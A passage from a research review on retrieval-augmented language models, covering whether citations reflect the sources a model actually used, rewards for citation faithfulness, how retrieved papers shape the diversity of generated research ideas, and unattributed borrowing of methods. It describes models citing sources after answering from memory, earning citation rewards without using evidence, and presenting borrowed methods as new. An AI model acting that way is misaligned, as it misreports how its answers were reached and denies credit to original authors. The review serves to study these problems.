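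A source may change after the model has learned its contents. If the council corrects the year on the weighbridge page from 1911 to 1912, a system that relies on the page will give 1912 as soon as it retrieves the new version, but one that relies on memory may keep writing 1911 while citing a page that now reads 1912. The smallest date changes in the test by Abbas and colleagues resemble this correction, and the two models given them kept the old date in 4.6% and 8.5% of cases. Similarly, if a hospital withdraws a guideline and wants to find every answer that depended on it, a search through the citations will miss any answer that used the guideline but cited something else.

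Whether the model relied on its source also matters when a claim is hard to check. A patient who can't judge whether a medical paper supports an answer may still trust it because it seems to come from the paper. Suppose a hospital's guidelines are right 99% of the time and the model's memory is right 80% of the time. If the model took its answer from a guideline and read it correctly, the answer is about as reliable as the guideline. If the model recalled the answer and then cited a guideline that shares some of its words, the answer may be little more reliable than the model's memory. Van Dort and Heuss point out that this could most harm people who depend on such systems and lack the expertise to check them.

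Some people read a citation as an account of how the model reached its answer. An engineer who wants to fix a wrong answer needs to know which passage caused it, and so does an investigator who suspects someone has planted false text in the collection. A citation chosen because it fits the answer could lead either of them to the wrong document.

### Training models to use their evidence

A model can earn a reward for citation support without using the source it cites. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes training a research agent with a reward of this kind. A judge scores each claim 1, 0.5 or 0 for how well the cited text supports it, and a separate part of the reward checks that the citation points to text the agent retrieved. An agent that wrote a claim from memory and then retrieved a supporting snippet would get full marks.

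Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, based their reward on context ablation instead. They add the drop in probability when the cited sentences E are removed to the change in probability when only those sentences remain. The log p(y | x, D) terms cancel, which leaves

reward = log p(y | x, E) − log p(y | x, D without E).

If the answer has a probability of 0.7 with only the cited sentences and 0.2 without them, the reward is log 3.5, or about 1.25. The model proposed up to ten sets of citations for each statement, and the system kept the set with the highest reward. The researchers then trained the model to prefer that set.

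Training raised a standard score for citation quality from 73.8 to 77.9 out of 100, and to 79.1 when the trained model also chose among several candidates. The correctness of the answers hardly changed, going from 69.6 to 69.8. An early version of the training taught the model to cite too much text, because longer citations tended to earn higher rewards, so Chuang and colleagues corrected for length.

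The citation quality score measures how well the citations support the statements, as judged by GPT-4o, so it doesn't directly show whether the new citations were more faithful. The training examples paired the same statements with different citations. The method can therefore teach a model to cite the sentences that influenced it most, but it isn't designed to make the model rely more on its sources.

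In *Beyond Correctness*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) retrained the search agent Search-R1 with an extra reward when the reasoning it writes after a search makes proper use of the results. The table gives averages over seven question sets.

| Training | Reasoning that uses the search results | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers only | 60.8% | 43.1% |
| Extra reward introduced gradually | 69.7% | 44.7% |
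| Extra reward from the start | 76.6% | 43.3% |

The gradual version improved on both measures. Starting the extra reward earlier improved the use of search results but lost most of the accuracy gain, perhaps because the model had less chance to explore other ways of answering. Raising the extra reward's weight above 0.05, compared with 1 for a correct answer, also reduced performance. So a modest reward for using evidence doesn't seem to reduce accuracy, but too strong a reward can.

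In *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked the same question about models given a fixed set of documents. Their models write a plan, list the documents they will use, reason from them and then answer. The training rewards a correct answer, the right documents and the right format, and a judge checks whether the steps agree with one another and with the documents.

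This training raised a 7-billion-weight model's share of correct answers by 7.6 to 20.4 percentage points on three sets of questions, and the judge's overall faithfulness score by 13.0 to 25.4 points. Most of the improvement came from the other rewards. Adding the judge's reward raised accuracy by only 1.75 points on average and faithfulness by 1.89. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion weights, could not handle the full format and answered almost nothing correctly.

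In both studies, "faithful" describes the reasoning the model writes out. Liu and colleagues say they don't claim that this reasoning matches the computation that produced the answer. A model could still recall an answer and then write an argument from the documents to reach it, which would be post-rationalization on a larger scale.

The question sets also favour models that use the retrieved text, because that text comes from Wikipedia and is mostly right. Using text from a poorly vetted collection could reduce accuracy much more, but neither study tested one.

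Khan and Bhuyan propose adding the planting test to training, with a penalty whenever a citation follows the planted words. This would take few resources and need no judge. But they always planted the words at the end of a passage, so a model might learn only to ignore stray phrases there. Researchers would need a different test to find out whether training had made the citations more faithful, such as changing a fact in the passage the model cites.

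## Whether retrieved material widens or narrows invention, and whether its sources get credit

A citation for a fact can fail because the model didn't use the passage it cites. When a model generates ideas, relying too much on its sources is the more common problem. It may draw so heavily on a few retrieved papers that its ideas all resemble one another, and it may present a method from one of those papers as its own.

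### Ideas from one set of papers and from many

In a 2026 study, Wang and colleagues tested whether retrieved papers make research ideas more or less varied. They collected 24,836 papers that first appeared between January and July 2026 and chose 15 topics in machine learning. For each topic, five retrieval strategies each supplied ten sets of eight papers. Ten open-weight models each wrote five ideas from the titles and abstracts in each set, using a separate run for each idea so that no model saw its earlier ideas. Each model also wrote 50 ideas per topic from the topic's name alone. The models wrote 45,000 ideas in total.

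The main results come from four models released in 2025, before any of the papers appeared. Diversity here means the average distance between the embeddings of every pair of ideas. Ideas from the same eight papers were 5.6% to 17.9% less diverse than ideas written without papers, under all five strategies. But when Wang and colleagues pooled the ideas from all ten sets, they were 10.2% to 18.1% more diverse than ideas written without papers under four of the five strategies.

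Both results can hold because they average over different pairs of ideas. Fifty ideas form 1,225 pairs. If the ideas come in ten groups of five, only 100 of the pairs share a set of papers, and the other 1,125 join ideas from different sets. Suppose the average distance is 0.30 without papers, 0.25 between ideas from the same set and 0.34 between ideas from different sets. The pooled average is then

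(100 × 0.25 + 1,125 × 0.34) / 1,225 ≈ 0.33.

In this made-up case, diversity falls by 17% among ideas generated from the same set of papers but rises by 11% overall, because different sets lead to different ideas. A researcher who uploads eight papers and asks for 20 ideas will therefore probably get a narrower list than one who uploads nothing, while a system that changes the papers between runs may produce a wider one.

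The exception was a strategy that builds chains of papers by following citations backwards and forwards in time. Its pooled diversity was 0.8% below the level without papers, probably because its sets were so similar. Their centres were 0.046 apart on average, compared with 0.066 to 0.115 for the other strategies. The strategy that favoured the most-cited papers on a topic produced the most varied ideas.

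Retrieval had little effect on the average quality of the ideas. An automated judge gave ideas written without papers 5.83 out of 10, and the averages for the five strategies ranged from 5.72 to 5.91. It rated ideas based on papers as slightly more significant but less feasible. This judge agreed only weakly with human raters about quality, so these small differences mean little.

The effect on diversity also varied by subject. In reinforcement learning, all five strategies made the ideas more varied but lowered their quality scores, while in scientific and cognitive applications, all five made the ideas less varied and raised their scores.

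### Newer models

The gain in pooled diversity disappeared in the 2026 versions of the same four model families. Averaged over all five strategies, the difference in diversity between ideas written with and without papers went from +0.015 to −0.015 on the distance scale. The change came mostly from ideas written without papers, which became more varied by 0.027, while ideas based on papers were about as varied as before. Retrieval's effect on diversity fell by 0.060 for GLM and 0.049 for Qwen, but rose slightly for Nemotron.

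The gain still appears with three closed models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. Three of the strategies raised their pooled diversity by between 5% and 27%. A fourth, which combines similarity with shared technical terms and shared citations, lowered it for all three models. Its pooled figures were almost the same as its figures for single sets (0.224 and 0.223 for GPT-5.6 Luna), as if all its ideas had come from one set. This is hard to explain, since the same strategy produced a clear gain with the 2025 open models.

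The narrowing within a single set has been more consistent. It occurred in all three closed models under every strategy. It also occurred when Wang and colleagues let the 2026 open models reason before answering: the diversity of titles and core ideas fell by 17.1% to 24.5%. Reasoning raised the proposals' average quality score from 5.71 to 6.04 but slightly reduced overall diversity.

### A few papers dominate

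To find out which papers shaped an idea, Wang and colleagues used context ablation, removing one paper at a time. Call the average change in the model's predictions A₁ for the first paper, A₂ for the second, and so on. Paper k's share of the influence is

share of paper k = Aₖ / (A₁ + A₂ + … + A₈).

They calculated these shares separately for an idea's motivation, core idea, approach and validation plan. In 79.3% of ideas, no more than two different papers had the largest share in any of the four parts, and in 39.5% the same paper had the largest share in all four. When two ideas came from the same set of papers, the same paper had the largest share of a given part in 38.7% to 43.2% of cases, compared with 12.5% if the top paper for each idea were chosen at random.

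One set, for example, included a paper on LangFlow, which generates text by gradually refining noise, and one on TraceRouter, which finds and blocks the internal pathways that produce harmful content. One of the five ideas Gemma 4 wrote from this set proposed using TraceRouter's kind of blocking inside a text generator like LangFlow. TraceRouter had 67.6% of the influence on that proposal's core idea, while LangFlow had the most influence on its motivation and validation plan. Retrieval for ideas is meant to produce this kind of combination, but TraceRouter also had the most influence on the core idea in three of the other four proposals.

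Groups of ideas that drew on more varied papers were more varied, with a correlation of 0.70. The variety of both the papers and the ideas could depend on the topic or the set, so this correlation doesn't establish that forcing a model to rely on different papers would make its ideas more varied.

A paper's position in the prompt also affected its influence. Even after Wang and colleagues shuffled the papers, whichever came first received between 21.7% and 34.5% of the influence, depending on the model. An equal share would be 12.5%, and no other position received more than 16.4%. Many search systems put the closest match first. If the prompt keeps that order, the paper with the most influence may be the one least likely to suggest something unfamiliar.

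### How far ideas move from their starting papers

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, gave five systems sets of five related papers and collected 219,655 ideas in 12 scientific fields. They measured each idea's distance from the centre of its five starting papers and compared it with the distance for later human papers that cited those starting papers. The average distance was 0.322 for the generated ideas and 0.410 for the human papers.

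This comparison favours the human papers, because a later paper had to cite only one of the five starting papers to count as follow-on work. Suppose the five are about battery electrodes, and one introduces a way of imaging cracks. A study of cracks in concrete that cites it for the imaging technique would count, even though the study was not meant to extend battery research. The systems were given all five papers and had to propose something in that area. A fairer comparison would use human papers that cite several of the five.

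The experiment also has no condition without starting papers, so it can't show that the papers held the ideas back. The results for individual systems even suggest the opposite. The simplest system wrote an idea in one pass and could not search for more papers, and its ideas stayed closest to the starting papers, at 0.265. The four systems that could search all moved further away, averaging between 0.313 and 0.382. Searching may have helped, but these systems also criticised and revised their ideas, and the one that moved furthest was told to be "very innovative and unlike anything seen before".

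Moving further away did not always mean exploring more widely. That same system, Agent Laboratory, had the lowest average distance between its ideas in a research area, at 0.541, compared with 0.554 for all five systems and 0.599 for human papers in the same areas.

Part of that last gap may come from wording. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, point out that people express the same idea in different words, while models describe different ideas in similar words. In their data, two people's advice to eat more fruit had an embedding similarity of 0.37, compared with 0.71 for a model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope. The gap in diversity between people and a model was two to three times as large when measured with embeddings as when they sorted the ideas into categories.

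However, wording probably can't explain why generated ideas stay close to their starting papers. People wrote those papers, so a model's distinctive style should make its ideas less similar to them.

Tang and Yang also used a language model to separate each idea's research question from its methods. Only 10.5% of the ideas had a research question that was absent from the starting papers, while 90.4% included a new method. The systems mostly proposed new methods for problems already in the papers. That can be useful, but it means the person or system that selects the papers also chooses the problems.

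### Fixation

Psychologists use the term fixation for the pull of familiar examples and solutions on someone trying to think of new ones. In studies that Deng and colleagues review, product developers who saw examples of existing products produced fewer and less novel ideas. People also borrowed from examples without noticing, even after being told not to. Examples could plausibly have the same effect on a language model, since each token it writes depends on all the text before it.

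Deng and colleagues compared fixation in people and in GPT-4o. They had 99 people and 99 separate sessions of the model each propose ten fitness products, one after another. They sorted every idea by the kind of fitness it served, the psychological need it met and the form of the product, so each idea could add up to three new categories. People added an average of 1.020 categories per idea and the model 1.023, so both kept returning to categories they had already used.

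People were more varied as a group because they started with different kinds of ideas. The first ideas of ten people covered about 14 categories, compared with about nine for ten sessions of GPT-4o and about four for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models aren't always less varied, since the 2026 open models that Wang and colleagues tested were more varied than earlier ones when given no papers.

The earlier examples in this experiment were the model's own ideas, so the experiment is evidence only by analogy that retrieved papers cause fixation. The narrowing that Wang and colleagues found within each set is more direct evidence, because they changed only whether the model saw papers.

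A model can also fixate on what it learned in training. In *The Value of Not Knowing*, D'Ambrosio, Albalak and colleagues (2026) made small models ignorant of a topic and then asked them for ideas about it. They trained a model with about a billion weights on text from which they had removed almost everything about one topic, such as dental hygiene. They made a model with 7 billion weights forget the topic by training it further on other subjects until it did badly on questions about the topic. A much stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then developed each idea into a practical proposal.

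The small model with almost no knowledge of dental hygiene proposed a "tongue stone" that cleans the teeth when the user pushes it around with the tongue. The ordinary version tended to produce ideas like a better floss holder or a toothbrush with Bluetooth. An automated judge rated the first model's ideas as more novel but less feasible, though the difference in feasibility disappeared after Gemini developed the ideas. The larger model's ideas were also judged more novel on dental hygiene, vaccination and neuroevolution, which designs neural networks by imitating natural selection.

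There was no such gain on harder topics, which were neuroevolution for the billion-weight model and backpropagation for the larger one. Telling an ordinary model to pretend it had never heard of the topic didn't work as well as using a model that actually lacked the knowledge. A language model did all the judging, so some of the apparent novelty may be oddness that a human expert would dismiss.

D'Ambrosio and colleagues did not test retrieval, but their results bear on when to use it. A search for a field's leading papers supplies the knowledge that the ignorant models lacked, so a system could let the model propose something first and fetch the papers afterwards to make the proposal workable. Gemini's knowledge played a similar role in the experiment, though it made the proposals from different models more alike.

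### Borrowed methods

An idea that stays close to its sources may only restate one of their methods. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 research documents written by language models. Thirty-six were new proposals from a system that begins by retrieving related papers. The other 14 were examples that earlier studies had published to show what such systems could do.

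The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a one-to-one match with the method in one or two earlier papers). A score of 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three papers. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the researchers who wrote the suspected source papers whether they agreed. Those researchers confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 12 documents, or 24%. Including cases where Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the researchers would raise the share to 36%. None of the documents acknowledged the source.

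The experts were told to presume plagiarism, which may have led them to find more of it. In four cases, people who had written the supposed source lowered the score by at least two points. The experts didn't check any documents written by people, so the study can't show whether models borrow more than researchers do. With only 50 documents, the margin of error on the 24% is about 12 points either way. The study also doesn't show which methods came from retrieved papers and which came from the model's training data.

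The instructions may also have helped Gupta and Pruthi's experts find borrowing that other reviewers missed. In an earlier study, experts rated proposals from the same kind of system as more novel than proposals by people. Two of the four proposals published as examples in that study scored 4 or 5 when Gupta and Pruthi's experts looked for sources.

One of the two proposals described a way to measure how uncertain a language model is. Each step matched one in a published paper, but the proposal had renamed the parts. For example, the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix", a table of how strongly each pair of items in a network is linked, became a "resonance graph".

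Software that looks for matching words will miss this kind of borrowing. Take two invented descriptions of a method:

One can ask the model the same question ten times, measure how similar each pair of answers is, and treat low similarity as a sign of uncertainty.

> Draw repeated responses to one prompt, weight each connection in a network by shared meaning, and read loose connectivity as low confidence.

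The two share only small words such as "and" and "by", yet anyone who followed either would do nearly the same thing. The overlap test that Wen and colleagues ran on their generated stories can also miss ideas repeated in different words. A test strict enough to catch shared vocabulary would also flag honest papers, because researchers who work on the same problem use the same terms.

Gupta and Pruthi tested several detectors on proposals that GPT-4o had deliberately plagiarised, each from a single paper.

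| Detector | Plagiarised proposals caught |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, given the source paper | 89.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given the source paper | 88.8% |
| GPT-4o, searching for the source | 68.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, searching for the source | 51.3% |
| OpenScholar, an academic search system | 0% |
| Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector | 0% |

The last two rows cover only 36 proposals, and the others cover 480. OpenScholar compares meanings as well as words, so its failure shows that searching by meaning isn't always enough. The models recognised a borrowed method well when given the right paper, but did much worse when they had to find it. All the test proposals were plagiarised, so the figures don't show how often these detectors would wrongly flag original work.

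*Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (2026) describes a contest in detecting plagiarism by language models, in which several teams worked on methods for retrieving the original text.

### Novelty and credit

*Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar, 2026) tested whether more elaborate systems would avoid the problem. Six experts rated proposals from five systems. Two systems averaged 4.17 out of 5 for novelty, while one that only criticised and revised its own drafts averaged 2.17. The comparison rests on 30 ratings, and nobody searched for sources the proposals might have borrowed from. High novelty scores are weak evidence against borrowing, because the earlier experts also gave high novelty ratings to proposals from the kind of system Gupta and Pruthi tested.

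A new result can also fail to credit the work behind it. In 2026 OpenAI's models proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes one of the basic forces of nature, is mathematically well defined. The proof passed the tests set by a committee of physicists. But Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, report that the proof does not properly credit the earlier work its construction relies on.

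Such an omission can be unintentional. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) argues that missing attribution is built into how models generate text, because they can reproduce ideas from training without any record of their sources. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) warns that this can harm science as a whole. If others can't trace an idea to the person who had it, that person gains less of a reputation from it, and researchers have less reason to do original work.

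Retrieval could help with crediting sources, because the system has an exact list of the papers it supplied. The list doesn't by itself show which papers the model used, and there is no such list for ideas that came from parametric memory.

### Whether a model can name its sources

Wang and colleagues asked models to report which of the eight papers had contributed to each part of an idea the models had just written. For 77.6% of idea parts, the report included the paper with the most influence according to context ablation.

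A model could score well without using any information about a particular idea, by listing many papers each time or always naming the few that usually dominate a set. To account for this, Wang and colleagues also checked each idea against the reports for other ideas from the same eight papers. Those reports included the most influential paper for 53.0% of parts. The difference of 24.6 percentage points between this figure and the original score better measures what the models could report about a specific idea.

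In one of the failures, GLM-4 proposed a way to make outputs in different media, such as text and images, agree. The method came from *The Indra Representation Hypothesis for Multimodal Alignment*, which describes each item by its relationships to all the others. That paper accounted for 82.7% of the influence on the approach, but GLM-4 credited three papers on image generation and visual reasoning, which together accounted for 10.3%.

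A reader could still have found the source, because the title of GLM-4's proposal began with "Indra Representation Hypothesis". If the model had also renamed the method, as in the proposal with the resonance graph, the reader would have had much less to search for.

Other failures are less serious. One idea combined two papers about deciding when to stop renting and buy, which accounted for 36.7% and 36.6% of the influence on its core. The model named the second but not the first, and the test counted this as a miss.

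Context ablation is an imperfect standard. Its scores had a correlation of 0.454 with human ratings of how much each paper contributed, although the raters agreed with one another even less, at 0.360. A paper can supply the problem, the method or the way to test it, and people may weigh these differently. A distinctive term from a paper may also affect the score as much as a borrowed method does. The 77.6% therefore measures how often two imperfect methods agree, and models could name their main source more or less often than that.

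### Changing the papers and showing the sources

There is fairly good evidence that someone who uses retrieval for ideas can get more variety by changing the papers between runs. In the tests on the 2025 models, ideas pooled from different sets of papers were more varied than ideas from a single set under every strategy. But the sets have to differ in substance. Sets whose centres were further apart tended to produce more varied ideas, and the citation chains gave little benefit because they kept returning to similar papers. With newer models, it may also be worth including some runs without any papers, since the ideas from such runs are now about as varied as the pooled ones.

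Shuffling the papers would at least stop the same one from always coming first. Wang and colleagues did not test whether shuffling, or removing the paper that dominates a set, would make the ideas more varied.

Changing the instructions can also help. Deng and colleagues gave each session of GPT-4o the viewpoint of a different ordinary person, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for libraries. This spread out the starting points but increased fixation within each session. Fixation fell when they asked the model to write ten short titles and make them more different from one another before expanding them. With both changes, 83 sessions covered 240 combinations of categories, compared with 196 for 83 people. The title procedure did not reduce fixation in people.

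*IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with 25 prompts, many based on methods that designers use to escape familiar solutions. Simple prompts made the ideas more original, but different models still tended to produce similar ones. If many researchers use the same few models and search tools, each could get a varied list of ideas that largely overlaps with the others' lists.

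The usual way to give credit is to show the sources with each idea. Asking a model for citations isn't enough when it has to recall them. In preliminary tests by Gupta and Pruthi, models required to cite sources in their proposals mostly named a few well-known papers. Choosing from eight papers in the prompt is easier. When Wang and colleagues asked a model to report its sources as it wrote, it listed the most influential paper for 71.9% of idea parts, slightly less often than when they asked afterwards. Ideas from the same set of papers were also 10% closer together, but with only five topics this could easily be chance.

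A safer design would list every paper the system supplied and use context ablation to mark the ones that mattered most. The ablation takes an extra model run for each paper and requires token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide in full.

Such a list would make borrowed methods easier to catch. In Gupta and Pruthi's tests, models recognised 89% of plagiarised proposals when they had the source, but at most 69% when they had to search for it. A reviewer with a short list of likely sources would have nearly as easy a task as a model given the source, provided that the borrowed method came from one of those listed. Neither study tested whether people who see such a list find more borrowed methods, and few readers of factual answers open the sources.

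A proposal can also cite a paper as general background and still present that paper's method as its own contribution. *RINI* (2026) describes a system that checks whether a proposal acknowledges that earlier work established the method and whether any claimed extension is real. The system then rewrites only the passages with overstated claims.
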